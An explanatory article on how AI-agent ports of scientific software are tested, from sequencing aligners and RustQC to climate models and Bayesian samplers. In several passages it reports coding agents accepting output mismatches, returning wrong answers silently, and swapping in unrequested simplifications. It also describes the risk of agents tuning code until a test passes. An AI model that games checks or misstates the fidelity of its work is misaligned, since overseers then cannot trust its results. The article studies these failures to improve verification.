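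The clearest case involved base quality, the score a sequencer gives each letter to express how likely that letter is to be wrong. A score of 35 means a chance of about 1 in 3,200. Text files store each score with 33 added so that it can be written as a printable character, but the binary files that aligners produce store the plain number. rustar-aligner did not subtract the 33, so a score of 35 became 68, which means a chance of about 1 in 6 million, and the reported average quality roughly doubled.

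The port could therefore agree with STAR on more than 99.8% of reads while every quality score it wrote was wrong. Anyone who knows sequencing data would find an average score of 68 absurd, but a program that uses the scores to judge which letters are reliable would treat nearly all of them as reliable.

The pipeline exposed two more faults in rustar-aligner. It put unmapped reads in the wrong categories in its summary and left information about paired reads out of a separate file. Salmon, a program that estimates gene activity, uses that file, and its estimates got worse. A tester can look for such gaps before running a pipeline by listing every field in every output file and marking the ones that the harness compares.

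### RustQC and the extra month

RustQC replaces 15 programs that check the quality of RNA-sequencing data. The original programs each read the data separately, and RustQC does their work in a single pass. Philip Ewels, who led the project, had never written Rust before (Ewels 2026, *Introducing RustQC*). He didn't review the agents' code line by line, so the evidence that RustQC is correct comes from comparing its outputs with the originals'.

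The first version of RustQC took days to write, but matching the original outputs took another month of close supervision. Ewels began with small tests of single tools, then built a larger test pipeline, and finally ran nf-core/rnaseq twice, once with the original tools and once with RustQC. The harness reported any change in a value, column, header or filename. Crashes were rare, and most failures were small differences in numbers or formatting.

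Many of the unusual cases appeared only in large, real datasets. Size explains part of this, since a case that occurs once in a million reads should turn up about 186 times in a dataset of 186 million reads. Real data also contain patterns of errors that are hard to simulate, so Ewels used public data from several organisms and sample preparation methods.

Because the agents tended to accept differences they had noticed, Ewels never let them decide whether an output was correct. They also had to be pushed to make RustQC stop with an error, instead of returning a wrong answer, when given something it didn't support. A harness can't check a feature that nobody thought to test, but with an error message the user at least learns that the feature is missing.

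### From one routine to a whole physical model

Two teams that translated physical models from Fortran to JAX in 2026 tested the translations in stages. In *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026) used agents to translate a 19,000-line model of how plants exchange heat, water and carbon with the air. Ordinary software first identified which modules depend on which, so that the agents could translate each module after the ones it uses.

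Agents also wrote Fortran test programs that ran 32 routines from 10 modules on fixed inputs and saved the results. The translated code had to reproduce the saved outputs to within one part in 10,000. If it failed, another agent tried to repair it, and this repeated until the module passed or the agents flagged it for a person. Lahlou and colleagues also give a looser criterion for passing a module, an average error below 1% on inputs held back from the repair work. Some routines depended too much on the rest of the model to run alone, so the team could test them only as part of the whole model.

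Running the assembled model exposed errors that the module tests had missed, including arrays of the wrong shape and inconsistent indexing between modules. Fortran normally numbers the items in an array from 1 and Python from 0, so even if two modules pass their own tests, one may supply the value for the fifth layer of leaves when the other needs the fourth.

After repairs, the team compared the port with the Fortran model over 1,488 half-hourly steps and reported that the two agreed. The data came from one walnut orchard in May 2007, so other seasons, climates and kinds of vegetation remain untested.

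### Testing gradients that the original never had

Lahlou and colleagues wanted a JAX version because JAX can calculate *gradients*, which show how much each output changes when a parameter changes slightly. Fitting the model to observations is much faster with gradients. The Fortran program doesn't produce gradients, so the team needed another oracle to check them.

They used *finite differences*, running the model with a parameter slightly raised and slightly lowered, then dividing the change in output by the change in the parameter. If raising a parameter from 0.99 to 1.01 increases photosynthesis from 19.8 to 20.2, the gradient is about 0.4/0.02, or 20. The team required agreement within 1%, and the tested gradients agreed to within 0.01%. They tested the exchanges of individual leaves because the test code added up the totals for the whole canopy in a way that JAX couldn't differentiate.

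A port can match every output and still have broken gradients. For example, a function might return the square root of x when x is positive and zero otherwise. At x = 0 it correctly returns zero. But when JAX calculates the gradient, it differentiates both branches and multiplies the slope of the unused one by zero. The slope of the square root is infinite at x = 0, and zero times infinity is "not a number". Of the 48 bugs the team recorded while getting the gradients to work, 17 were of this type. The agents fixed all 17 at the first attempt by keeping the value slightly above zero.

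The agents fixed 81.2% of the 48 bugs at the first attempt, and the rest needed a person to redefine the task. The hardest bugs involved routines that repeat a calculation until the result stops changing. Differentiating through all the repetitions produced one gradient of about 10¹⁴⁵, so the team replaced that method with a formula for the gradient at the final result. Three bugs were in the diagnostics, including an unstable step size for the finite differences. People spent an estimated 10 to 15 hours on oversight across 46 agent sessions.

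A zero gradient can be correct, but it can also come from a bug in the port. In a test of ten parameters, three had gradients of exactly zero because the chosen version of the model doesn't use them. A parameter also has a zero gradient if the port accidentally overwrites it before the calculation begins, a mistake the agents made. Finite differences from the port can't separate the two cases, because changing an overwritten parameter doesn't affect the output either. Changing the parameter in the Fortran program would separate them, because the output there would change if the model uses the parameter.

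### Four language models, one rain scheme

*Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (Linck, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) describes LAFT, a system built at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. The researchers tested it on the Kessler scheme, a fairly small routine that calculates how cloud water turns into rain in each vertical column of air.

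LAFT checks a translation in four stages. It looks for forbidden constructions in the code, runs the code on artificial inputs, runs the full calculation on the same inputs as the Fortran program, and compares the numbers. After a repair, the translation goes back to the first stage, and LAFT gives up after five failed attempts. Fortran and JAX arrange tables of numbers differently in memory. LAFT uses ordinary software with its own tests to convert between the two arrangements, so the language model cannot swap rows and columns by mistake.

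To set the limit for the final comparison, Linck and colleagues compiled the Fortran program in 22 ways, using different compilers, optimisation settings and hardware. The 22 versions gave 15 distinct sets of results. A translation passed if its difference from the reference was no larger than the largest difference between any two Fortran versions. All four translations passed on all six outputs. Relative to its limit, the largest difference was in water vapour, at 87%.

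The translations varied much more in speed:

| Version | How it processes columns of air | Time for 10,000 columns | Speed relative to Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Fortran, one processor core | One at a time | 496 ms | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Together | 7.3 ms | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Together | 7.3 ms | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Together | 3.1 ms | 163 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One at a time | 6,272 ms | 0.08 |

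The JAX versions ran on a graphics processor, and the times exclude moving data to and from it. For a million columns, Gemini's version takes about 0.15 seconds to calculate, and moving the data adds about a second.

Qwen's translation gave the right numbers but kept a loop that processes columns one at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics processor. Five attempts to remove the loop failed. The result is also weaker evidence about Qwen than it appears in the table, because Qwen wrote only the draft, and Claude Code ran the tests and made the repairs.

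The numerical test covered one call of the scheme on 128 columns. Linck and colleagues warn that compiling the program in many ways doesn't test branches that only special values trigger, and that rounding differences would grow over a longer simulation. They didn't test gradients, so a bug like the square-root example could remain.

### The Henriksson laboratory's translations

Over 11 weeks, the Henriksson laboratory attempted about 40 translations, and it considers 35 of them ready for early adopters. It already uses the code in production but still expects to find translation bugs.

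The agents compared each translation with the original, first on synthetic data and then on real data. They also audited the code file by file, and a file had to pass two audits in a row without complaints. For VTK, a large graphics library, this took about four days. Tests on real data found errors that the audits and comparison tools had missed. When an agent got stuck, the cause was usually outside the functions it was examining. Assigning several agents to different parts of the code at once widened the search.

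Programs that report p-values were especially difficult. The agents often changed the order of arithmetic, which altered the p-values slightly. Genes then appeared in a different order in the results, and some disappeared because their p-values had crossed a cut-off. A harness that compares only the final lists would report missing genes, when the p-values might differ only in the last few digits. Comparing the p-values before the program sorts and filters them shows the size of the discrepancy. Henriksson restored the original order of operations, so he could not use some processor instructions that would have made the programs faster.

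Two attempts to translate BLAST, a standard program for searching DNA and protein sequences, failed. Much of BLAST's code is generated during the build by templates and other code. Many of its functions therefore have no single counterpart in the source, so the laboratory's method of comparing one original function with one Rust function does not work.

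## Random samplers and chaotic simulations

A port of a decision-tree program should reproduce the original's results apart from rounding and ties. Even a correct port of some programs, such as random samplers and climate models, can't meet that standard. The ported sampler uses different random numbers from the original, and a climate model's equations magnify tiny rounding differences until the two versions' results diverge. Testers then have to compare distributions of results, which takes many runs and can miss faults that a direct comparison would catch.

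### How correct programs drift apart

Given the same seed, R and a typical Rust library produce different random numbers. A tester can record the numbers the original program used and feed them to the port, then compare the two programs step by step, as with deterministic software. This works only while both programs use the numbers in the same order, so the method fails if the port spreads the work over several threads or switches to a different sampling method.

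Rounding can have the same effect without any randomness. Suppose a program starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). A second program might compute 4x − 4x², which is the same formula multiplied out. The two round differently in about the sixteenth digit, and the difference roughly doubles at each step. After fifty-odd steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other, although neither program has a bug. Systems that magnify small differences in this way are called *chaotic*, and the atmosphere is one of them.

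### What a set of draws is worth

A Bayesian program combines a prior with data to produce a *posterior distribution*, which describes what the analyst should believe after seeing the data. Most models have no formula for the posterior, so a sampler generates thousands of random draws from it, and the analyst reports their mean and spread.

The usual samplers make each draw by moving a short way from the last one, so neighbouring draws resemble each other. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well. If each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically, the effective sample size is one nineteenth of the number of draws, or about 420 for 8,000 draws. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the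 typical error in the estimated mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. With an effective sample size of 400, the typical error is 0.05 posterior standard deviations.

A sampler can also get stuck in one region. To check for this, analysts run several chains of draws and calculate *R-hat*, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value near 1 means the chains gave similar results.

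### The bayesm rewrite

bayesm is an R package for Bayesian models, mostly of how people choose between products. Peter Rossi published it in 2005 and still maintains it. One of the case studies in Li and colleagues describes how Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite it in Rust. Their opening prompt told the model to test for exact agreement with the original on synthetic data, or statistical agreement where exact agreement was impossible. After that they mostly typed "continue". Prompting and guidance took less than five hours of an engineer's time.

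The main test used data from a digital camera survey in which 332 people each made 16 choices among five options. The model allows each person to have different preferences and estimates the population mean of each preference. For each mean, Bai and Ho divided the difference between the two programs' estimates by the posterior standard deviation from the original program. A result above 0.25 counted as a failure.

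| Draws | Threads used by the rewrite | Time in R | Time in Rust | Largest gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 146.4 s | 63.3 s | 0.177 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 146.4 s | 33.6 s | 0.043 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 564.4 s | 208.5 s | 0.237 |
| 200,000 | 8 | 564.4 s | 59.3 s | 0.049 |

The rewrite passed all four comparisons. It also passed with four other functions, where it ran 2.5 to 5.8 times as fast as the original, and reproduced the results of a published pricing study.

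### What the 0.25 rule lets through

The rule is defensible. If a port shifts a posterior by a quarter of a standard deviation, the posterior's 95% interval still covers the right value about 94.3% of the time, and few researchers would reach a different conclusion because of the shift.

As a test for bugs, though, the rule is loose. If each program has 400 effective draws, each mean has a typical error of 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference between them has a typical error of about 0.07. A limit of 0.25 is three and a half times that, so a correct port will almost never fail, but a port with a real bias of 0.2 will pass about three times in four.

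Longer runs allow a stricter limit. With 10,000 effective draws in each program, the typical chance difference falls to 0.014, and a bias of 0.2 would be easy to detect by comparing the observed difference with that figure. If the limit stays at 0.25, however, the longer run makes the biased port more likely to pass.

In the camera results, the gap of 0.237 could easily be due to chance if each program had only a couple of hundred effective draws, but would be strong evidence of a fault if each had several thousand. The case study gives no effective sample sizes for these runs. Doubling the number of draws should shrink chance differences by about 30%, yet the largest gap on one thread grew. If chance explains the 0.237 gap, it is also surprising that a run of the same length on eight threads came within 0.049 on every population mean. Repeating the run a few times with new seeds would show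 whether the single-threaded version has a small bias.

The rule also checks only means, so it can miss errors in the variance. In a simple example from Talts and colleagues, an unknown value μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement y equals μ plus noise with variance 1. The posterior mean is y/2. If a program mistakenly uses 10 for both variances, the posterior mean is still y/2, so the program passes the 0.25 rule. But its posterior variance is 5 instead of 0.5, which makes the intervals more than three times too wide.

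### An inverted scale

Bai and Ho then asked for two extensions, and neither worked correctly at first. One added *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which uses the slope of the posterior to travel further between draws, and the *No-U-Turn Sampler* (NUTS), a version of HMC that sets the travel distance automatically. The original package has neither sampler, so the reference for both was the rewrite's own standard sampler.

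HMC needs a rough estimate of how wide the posterior is for each parameter, so that it can take long steps in directions where the posterior is wide and short steps where it is narrow. The function that supplied this estimate returned the precision (one divided by the variance) instead of the variance, the same mix-up that can happen between R and BUGS.

The fault hardly mattered when all the parameters had similar widths. If every variance is 4, the sampler receives 1/4 for each, so all its steps are too short by the same factor, and automatic step-size tuning makes up for it. But if the variances are 4 and 1/4, the sampler receives 1/4 and 4, and no single step size can correct both.

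The hierarchical choice model passed every check despite the bug because its parameters had similar widths. With four coefficients, NUTS had an R-hat of 1.001 and at least 5,123 effective draws for every parameter. Its largest difference from the standard sampler was 0.095, about what chance would produce.

The bug showed up in a model of count data, where one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others'. NUTS should have taken its longest steps in that parameter but took its shortest, so the parameter barely moved. A run of 4,000 draws yielded only 24 effective draws. When Bai and Ho set NUTS to ignore the learned widths, it took steps 30 times as large and yielded 368 effective draws.

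The narrow parameters had the opposite problem. Their steps were too long, so successive draws jumped from one side of the posterior to the other. Because such jumps largely cancel in an average, the formula for effective sample size gave values around 3.6 times the number of draws. A check for low values alone would have missed the problem. HMC's draws still alternated after the repair, so Bai and Ho capped the effective sample size at the 64,000 draws they had. The separate effective sample size for the tails of the distribution was only 987.

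An inverted scale slows a sampler but leaves its target distribution correct, so convergence diagnostics such as R-hat could detect the error. A sampler that converges smoothly to the wrong distribution can pass all of these diagnostics.

### HART and the correlation of 0.991

The other extension was a port of bayesm.HART, a separate R package that uses decision trees to predict people's preferences from their characteristics. Bai and Ho compared the two versions on the package's own example, which has 946 bank customers and 14 coefficients. Across all customers and coefficients, the port's predictions correlated at 0.991 with the original's. But the average prediction differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations for 11 of the 14 coefficients, including a difference of −1.20 for customers' attitude to out-of-state banks.

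Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and is unaffected by differences in level and scale. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Pooling the coefficients weakens the measure further, because a port can score well just by getting the large differences between coefficients right.

The cause was that the agents had simplified how HART shrinks the effects of its trees towards zero, which it does to avoid fitting noise. In the original, the strength of the shrinkage depends on each coefficient's scale, which the model estimates as it runs. The agents replaced this with one fixed constant for all 14 coefficients.

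Bai and Ho confirmed this by changing the constant. The model explained 0.063 of the variation in the out-of-state preference with a tighter constant, 0.152 with the default and 0.272 with a looser one. The original explained 0.214. A value between the default and the looser one would presumably have matched that figure, and an agent allowed to tune the constant might have stopped there, with the other coefficients still wrong. Doubling the number of trees to 60 didn't help either.

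After the correction, changing the old constant correctly has no effect on the result. This doesn't show that the port now agrees with the original on the bank data, and the case study gives no new count of failing coefficients. The old count was noisy anyway, since changing only the random seed altered it.

### Simulation-based calibration

The remaining fault was in how NUTS built its path between draws. Comparing means didn't reveal it because the fault biased a covariance that describes how preferences vary between people. Bai and Ho found it with *simulation-based calibration* (SBC), a test that Talts and colleagues developed from earlier work. SBC needs a way to simulate data from the model, but not the original program.

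The one-measurement model above makes a small example:

1. Draw a true value from the prior, say μ = 0.8.
2. Simulate a measurement from it, say y = 1.3.
3. Give the sampler only the measurement and ask for nine independent posterior draws. Suppose they are −0.41, 0.02, 0.21, 0.48, 0.66, 0.83, 1.02, 1.29 and 1.74.
4. Count how many draws are below the true value. Here five are, so the rank is 5.
5. Repeat with a new true value and new data each time, and plot how often each rank from 0 to 9 occurs.

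If the sampler is correct, the true value and the nine draws all come from the same distribution given the measurement, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, from smallest to largest. In 1,000 repeats, each rank should occur about 100 times, though the counts will usually vary by chance between about 75 and 125.

The shape of the plot gives a clue to the fault. If the draws are too high on average, the true value tends to rank low, so the plot tilts to the left. If they are too low, it tilts to the right. A U shape means the posterior is too narrow, because the true value often falls at the edges of the draws or beyond them. A hump in the middle means the posterior is too wide.

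Talts and colleagues' example contains an error that SBC would catch. They give the posterior standard deviation as 0.5, but 0.5 is the variance and the standard deviation is about 0.71. A sampler that used 0.5 as the standard deviation would rank the true parameter value in the lowest tenth about 18% of the time, and in the highest tenth just as often. The program with both variances set to 10, which passed the comparison of means, would almost never rank it in either tenth.

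A correct sampler can also produce a U shape if successive draws are too similar. Testers therefore *thin* the draws first, keeping only every tenth or hundredth, for example, so that the remaining draws are nearly independent.

In the bayesm extension, the plot for the covariance was tilted before the repair and flat within chance afterwards. Li and colleagues report these changes for the faults in both extensions:

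| Fault | Measure | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted variance | Worst R-hat in the count model | 1.071 | 1.001 |
| NUTS path | SBC ranks for the covariance | Tilted | Consistent with flat |
| Fixed constant in HART | Range of explained variation when the constant changes | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| Large matrix rebuilt at every step of HART | Running time with 44 columns | 4.71 s | 0.56 s |

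Bai and Ho finished by running SBC on every corrected sampler, with 500 to 1,000 replications per model, and found no remaining deviations.

With 500 or 1,000 replications, SBC is much more sensitive to a steady bias than the 0.25 rule is. If every posterior is 0.2 standard deviations too high, the true value's average rank among the draws falls from 50% of the way up to about 44.4%. Chance typically moves that average by only 1.3 percentage points in 500 replications and 0.9 in 1,000, so the bias would be obvious.

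Each SBC replication requires a complete model fit. The rewrite takes 63 seconds to produce 100,000 draws on the camera data, so 1,000 such fits would take nearly 18 hours on one thread. The fits are independent, so they can run in parallel on a cluster, and shorter runs are often enough. SBC is still too slow to run after every small change that an agent makes, but Talts and colleagues suggest that even a few simulations can catch gross errors.

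A port can fail simulation-based calibration (SBC) without having a bug, because some models cause even a correct sampler to produce biased draws. Talts and colleagues ran SBC on Stan, a widely used Bayesian program, and found biased draws for one hierarchical model. Rewriting the model in a mathematically equivalent form removed the bias. It is therefore worth running SBC on the original software as well as the port.

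### What SBC can miss

In its basic form, SBC passes a sampler that ignores the data and always returns draws from the prior. The true value also comes from the prior, so the ranks are still uniform. Many researchers thought this weakness was unavoidable.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that ranking only the parameters isn't enough. They proposed ranking other quantities too, especially the likelihood of the simulated data. A sampler that ignores the data tends to draw values that fit the data badly, so the true value's likelihood ranks too high. In their tests, this check detected such a sampler after a handful of simulations. It also detected a sampler that got each parameter right but missed the correlation between parameters.

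Smaller omissions are harder to catch. When the sampler ignored one of three data points, ranking the likelihood revealed the problem reliably after about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Porting code can introduce this kind of fault, because a loop that starts at 1 in a language that counts from 0 can skip one observation. Ranking the likelihood of the first data point alone revealed the fault quickly, so a tester who suspects an indexing error should also check the likelihoods of the first and last observations separately.

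Modrák and colleagues also tested three ways of making Stan sample a list of proportions in increasing order. One derivation had an exponent that was too small by one. This biased the results only somewhat, and the researchers doubt that an informal look would have revealed the problem. SBC detected it when they checked the smallest proportion and the prior density. Checking the likelihood of the data took longer to reveal it because the mistake was in the prior. Checking more quantities helps find errors, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

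A sampler's biases can also cancel, with values too high for some datasets and too low for others, so that the ranks look uniform overall. Or the sampler might fail only in a small region that the simulated data rarely reach. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) address both problems by drawing the true values from the posterior for the user's actual dataset. They then simulate new data from each draw and fit them together with the original data. In an example with 50 groups of five observations, ordinary SBC did not detect a problem even after many repeats, but posterior SBC did. They recommend ordinary SBC for people who develop samplers and posterior SBC for people analysing a particular dataset. Someone porting a package needs ordinary SBC, because future users' data are unknown.

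A more basic limit of SBC is that it only checks whether a sampler agrees with a simulator, and both can implement the wrong model. The fixed constant in HART defines a coherent model that differs from the original's. If the agents had written a simulator with the same constant, the port would have passed SBC, and only the comparison with bayesm.HART could show that the model had changed. The NUTS fault required SBC because the original package had no NUTS sampler to compare with. A rewrite that adds new methods therefore needs both SBC and comparison with the original.

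Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured this limit with 200 Bayesian programs that ran without errors but used a model that didn't suit the data. SBC alone flagged 5% of them, the same share as for correct programs. Comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model caught 56%. An unsuitable model is a fault when an agent writes a new model, but a faithful port should reproduce the original's model even if it is poor. In the same paper, nine language models wrote Bayesian programs from neutral descriptions, and between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) of the programs that ran used an unsuitable model.

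### Ensemble tests for climate models

A climate model usually gives identical output when it runs twice on the same machine. Moving it to another computer changes the rounding, and within days of simulated time the weather is different, although the climate should be the same.

Climate scientists deal with this by running the original model many times. *HECT* (2020) describes the method for the Community Earth System Model, a large American climate model. The runs start from temperatures that differ by about 10⁻¹⁴, far too little to matter physically. The spread of results across this *ensemble* of runs shows how much the output varies because of these tiny differences alone. If the new program's results fall outside the spread, something other than rounding has probably changed.

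The US National Center for Atmospheric Research used such a test when it replaced its Yellowstone supercomputer with Cheyenne, according to *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018). The test gives little information about the cause of a failure, though. The model has about 1.5 million lines of code, and tracing one failure took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition.

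*Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) points out that an ensemble test checks whether new results are distinguishable from the old ones, not whether they are correct. The test therefore suits a port, which should preserve the original's climate, but not a change such as a new physical process, which should alter the results. Linck and colleagues used a similar idea on a smaller scale when they based their limit on 22 compilations of the Fortran rain routine.

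### NICAM

An agent-written port went through a full ensemble comparison in 2026. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes how Claude Code translated NICAM, a Japanese global atmospheric model, from Fortran to C++ so that it could run on more kinds of graphics processor. The agent worked through about 140,000 lines of Fortran and produced 35,000 lines of C++.

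The researchers checked the port in three stages. They first ran individual routines on inputs saved from the Fortran model and required the outputs to match the original's to within a relative error of 10⁻¹³ or an absolute error of 10⁻¹². They then ran the assembled model beside the original for 30 or 60 steps of 30 seconds each. That is at most half an hour of simulated weather, short enough to compare the two models directly.

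These short runs caught a fault that the routine tests had missed. The amount of heat radiation reaching the ground was consistently wrong. The routine tests took the surface temperature from the saved Fortran data, but the full model has to calculate it at the start, and the port lacked that step.

For the ensemble, Ren and colleagues made 100 slightly different starting states by changing temperatures by up to 10⁻¹⁰ degrees, and ran both models from each state for ten simulated days. They summarised 59 quantities over the second half of each run, including energy budgets and global averages. Each result became a score:

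z = (result − Fortran mean) / Fortran standard deviation

For example, if the Fortran runs average 288.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a result of 288.03 scores 1.5. To score each Fortran run, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation from the other Fortran runs.

In both models, 95.3% of the 5,900 scores were between −2 and 2. A normal distribution would put 95.4% there, so the port's runs look much like additional runs of the original. The researchers ran this test outside the agent's working loop so the agent couldn't keep adjusting the code until it passed.

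The headline percentage is not very sensitive to shifts in the port's output, however. If the port shifted every quantity by 0.2 standard deviations, about 95.0% of the scores would still be within the range, and a shift of 0.5 would lower the share to 92.7%. Comparing the two ensembles' averages is a stronger test. With 100 runs each, the averages typically differ by 0.14 standard deviations by chance, so a shift of 0.5 would stand out, but a shift of 0.2 in a single quantity would not. Ren and colleagues compared the full distributions and found that they overlapped substantially, but set no formal pass mark.

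Global summaries can also hide regional errors, such as too much rain over one ocean and too little over another. *HECT* warns that losing information this way makes the test more likely to pass a change that alters the climate. Ten days is also too short to reveal a slow drift in soil moisture or sea ice.

### FESOM2

Slow drift matters more in an ocean model. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Code's port of FESOM2, a German ocean and sea-ice model with about 74,000 lines of core Fortran. Over five simulated years, sea-surface temperatures in the port and the original typically differed by 0.006 °C, and below 700 metres the researchers could not distinguish the average temperature difference from zero.

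They also divided the work so that part of it needed no statistical test. The agent translated the Fortran into plain C, then converted the C to Kokkos, a C++ library that lets one program run on ordinary and graphics processors. Only the translation from Fortran to C had to be judged on five-year statistics. The C and Kokkos versions used the same compiler, so on an ordinary processor the team could require bit-for-bit identical output over a full simulated year. Any difference at that stage meant the conversion contained a mistake. On graphics processors, which add numbers in a different order, they again accepted a close match.

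In the first author's earlier attempt, the language model kept making small "improvements", such as replacing a lookup table with an approximate formula. Each gave plausible output and took a long time to track down, which is why the team wanted exact checks where possible. For the new port, the team required a line-by-line translation and treated every departure from the Fortran's behaviour as a bug.

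Even so, a difference of 0.006 °C is hard to judge on its own. An ensemble of five-year runs of the original would show whether tiny changes to the starting temperatures produce differences of the same size.

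## When the original is wrong or gives no answer

A port that passes every comparison with the original program also reproduces the original's mistakes. Li and colleagues cite several cases in which such mistakes cast doubt on published findings. In a 2023 paper, researchers corrected one of these mistakes, in the radiation code of a NASA climate model for Mars. An agent that ported the model in 2022 and matched every output would have copied the error.

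Sometimes the original has no fixed answer to copy. Dai, Liu and colleagues found this in *ForTress* (2026) when they translated CARMA, a Fortran program that models particles in the air, to Python. CARMA reads some memory before storing anything in it, so its results depend on whatever the memory already contained. This affected six of CARMA's 27 tests, and the translation matched the original on all six once the researchers filled the memory with zeros in both programs. That is good evidence that the translation is faithful, but it doesn't show that CARMA's developers intended the value to be zero.

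### Copying a bug or fixing it

Ewels (2026) argues in *rewrites.bio* for copying the original's output exactly. A rewrite that gives different results is a different tool, so it can't rely on the original's record of testing and use. Even a small change in rounding makes new results harder to compare with those already in public databases. Copying also makes testing easier. If a port may differ wherever its developer thinks the original is wrong, an agent can explain away any mismatch as an improvement.

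The case for fixing the bug is that people act on the numbers. New users gain nothing from compatibility with a program they never used, and a faster port may spread the error further.

A developer can satisfy both sides by matching the original first and then adding the correction as a separate change that users can switch on or off. Ewels wants such changes off by default. That seems right for a rounding quirk, but hard to defend when a standard error is half its proper size. In that case, the correction should be on by default, with the old behaviour still available as an option.

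An agent's opinion that the original is wrong isn't enough to justify a fix. Ewels advises checking a suspected bug by hand, with the original tool and clean data, before reporting it to the tool's maintainers. Ewels also advises never offering AI-written test cases as evidence.

Users also need to know which version they have. csdid, a Stata command for estimating the effects of policies, is a good model. Its developers rewrote it in 2026 and deliberately changed several results. *Upgrading from csdid Version 1.82* lists each changed default beside the old behaviour and the option that restores it. For example, the old version compared places that adopted a policy only with places that never did. The new one also uses places that adopt it later, unless the user adds the option "nevertreated". The guide separately lists changes that no option can undo, including one that reverses the sign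 of some estimates. *csdid news* adds that Stata's usual archive distributes version 1.81, which differs from 1.82 in two further ways, so "the old csdid" could have meant either version.

The *Changelog* for fect, an R package for similar analyses, puts "Correctness fixes that change results" under a separate heading. For a port, storing both the original's output and the corrected output for each deliberate difference also helps, because a test can then fail if an agent later changes the port to match the original's output.

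### Six packages that disagreed

Csdid is one of several programs for *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how an outcome changed where a policy took effect with how it changed elsewhere. Suppose a town's homicide rate rises from 10 to 13 after a mental health centre opens, while the rate in comparison towns rises from 6 to 8. The estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1. In 2021 the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a popular version of the method for policies that start in different years in different places. It estimates an effect for each group and year, then averages these effects.

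Cunningham (2026), in *Six Packages, One Estimator*, tested six packages that implement this method in R, Stata and Python. The data covered mental health centres and homicide rates in Brazilian municipalities from 2002 to 2016. Claude Code wrote 96 scripts, which ran each package with the same 16 sets of *covariates*, the background variables used to make places comparable. Without covariates, all six estimates were between 0.3105 and 0.3122. With covariates, they often diverged. These are the results for five of the packages:

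| Covariates | did (R) | ddml (R) | differences (Python) | csdid (Stata) | csdid2 (Stata) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Population trend | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Three, including population trend | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Three economic variables | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For nine of the 16 sets, R's did package returned an effect of exactly zero with a missing standard error and no warning. The population variable has values around 10 billion, while another covariate, the rural share, is about 0.4. This difference in scale made the calculation so ill-conditioned that the package abandoned it. *Standardising* the covariates (rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) solved the problem and changed one of the zeros to 0.721.

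The packages still disagreed because of how they weight the comparison places. They estimate a *propensity score*, p, the probability that a place with given covariates gets a centre. Each comparison place then receives a weight of p/(1 − p). A score of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, 0.999 gives 999 and 0.9995 gives 1,999, so a tiny difference between scores near 1 can double a place's weight. When the covariates perfectly predict which places get a centre, the usual model for the scores has no finite solution, so each package stops its search at a different point and gets different weights.

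In *He fit the same statistical models with three different software* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says it makes sense that packages handle this problem differently, and suggests that such data can support only limited conclusions. If no comparison place resembles the treated ones, there may be no right number to report. Returning zero without a warning is still a fault, because a reader could take it for a finding of no effect.

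Cunningham's headline range, from 0 to 2.38, overstates the disagreement among working packages. His chart of the five packages in the table goes no higher than 1.6, so the 2.38 presumably came from the sixth, diff-diff, which he excluded because its estimates were unusable. The packages also didn't all use the same method. ddml estimates the propensity scores by machine learning. Cunningham blames csdid's high estimates on a variant that forces the covariates to balance exactly, but he says csdid2 uses that variant too. Since csdid2 gave 0.47 where csdid gave 1.15, the variant can't fully explain csdid's high estimates.

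### Why a majority vote is weak

When a port and its original disagree, a third implementation can show which of them is unusual. *Claude Code 24* summarizes an earlier post in which Cunningham argues for repeating an analysis in three languages. If each version has a 5% chance of a particular error, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three have it is 1 in 8,000.

Independence is a strong assumption. If one analysis in a hundred contains a mistake that all three versions share, all three will be wrong together in at least 1% of analyses. Cunningham's slides credit the six packages to six independent teams, but list Rios-Avila as an author of both csdid and csdid2. According to Callaway and Sant'Anna (2026), their R package *did* relies on another R package, DRDID. Until csdid was rewritten, it relied on a Stata package also called DRDID. An error in the formulas behind both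 DRDID packages would make R and Stata agree on a wrong result. Scripts that one coding agent writes in several languages can also share the same misunderstanding.

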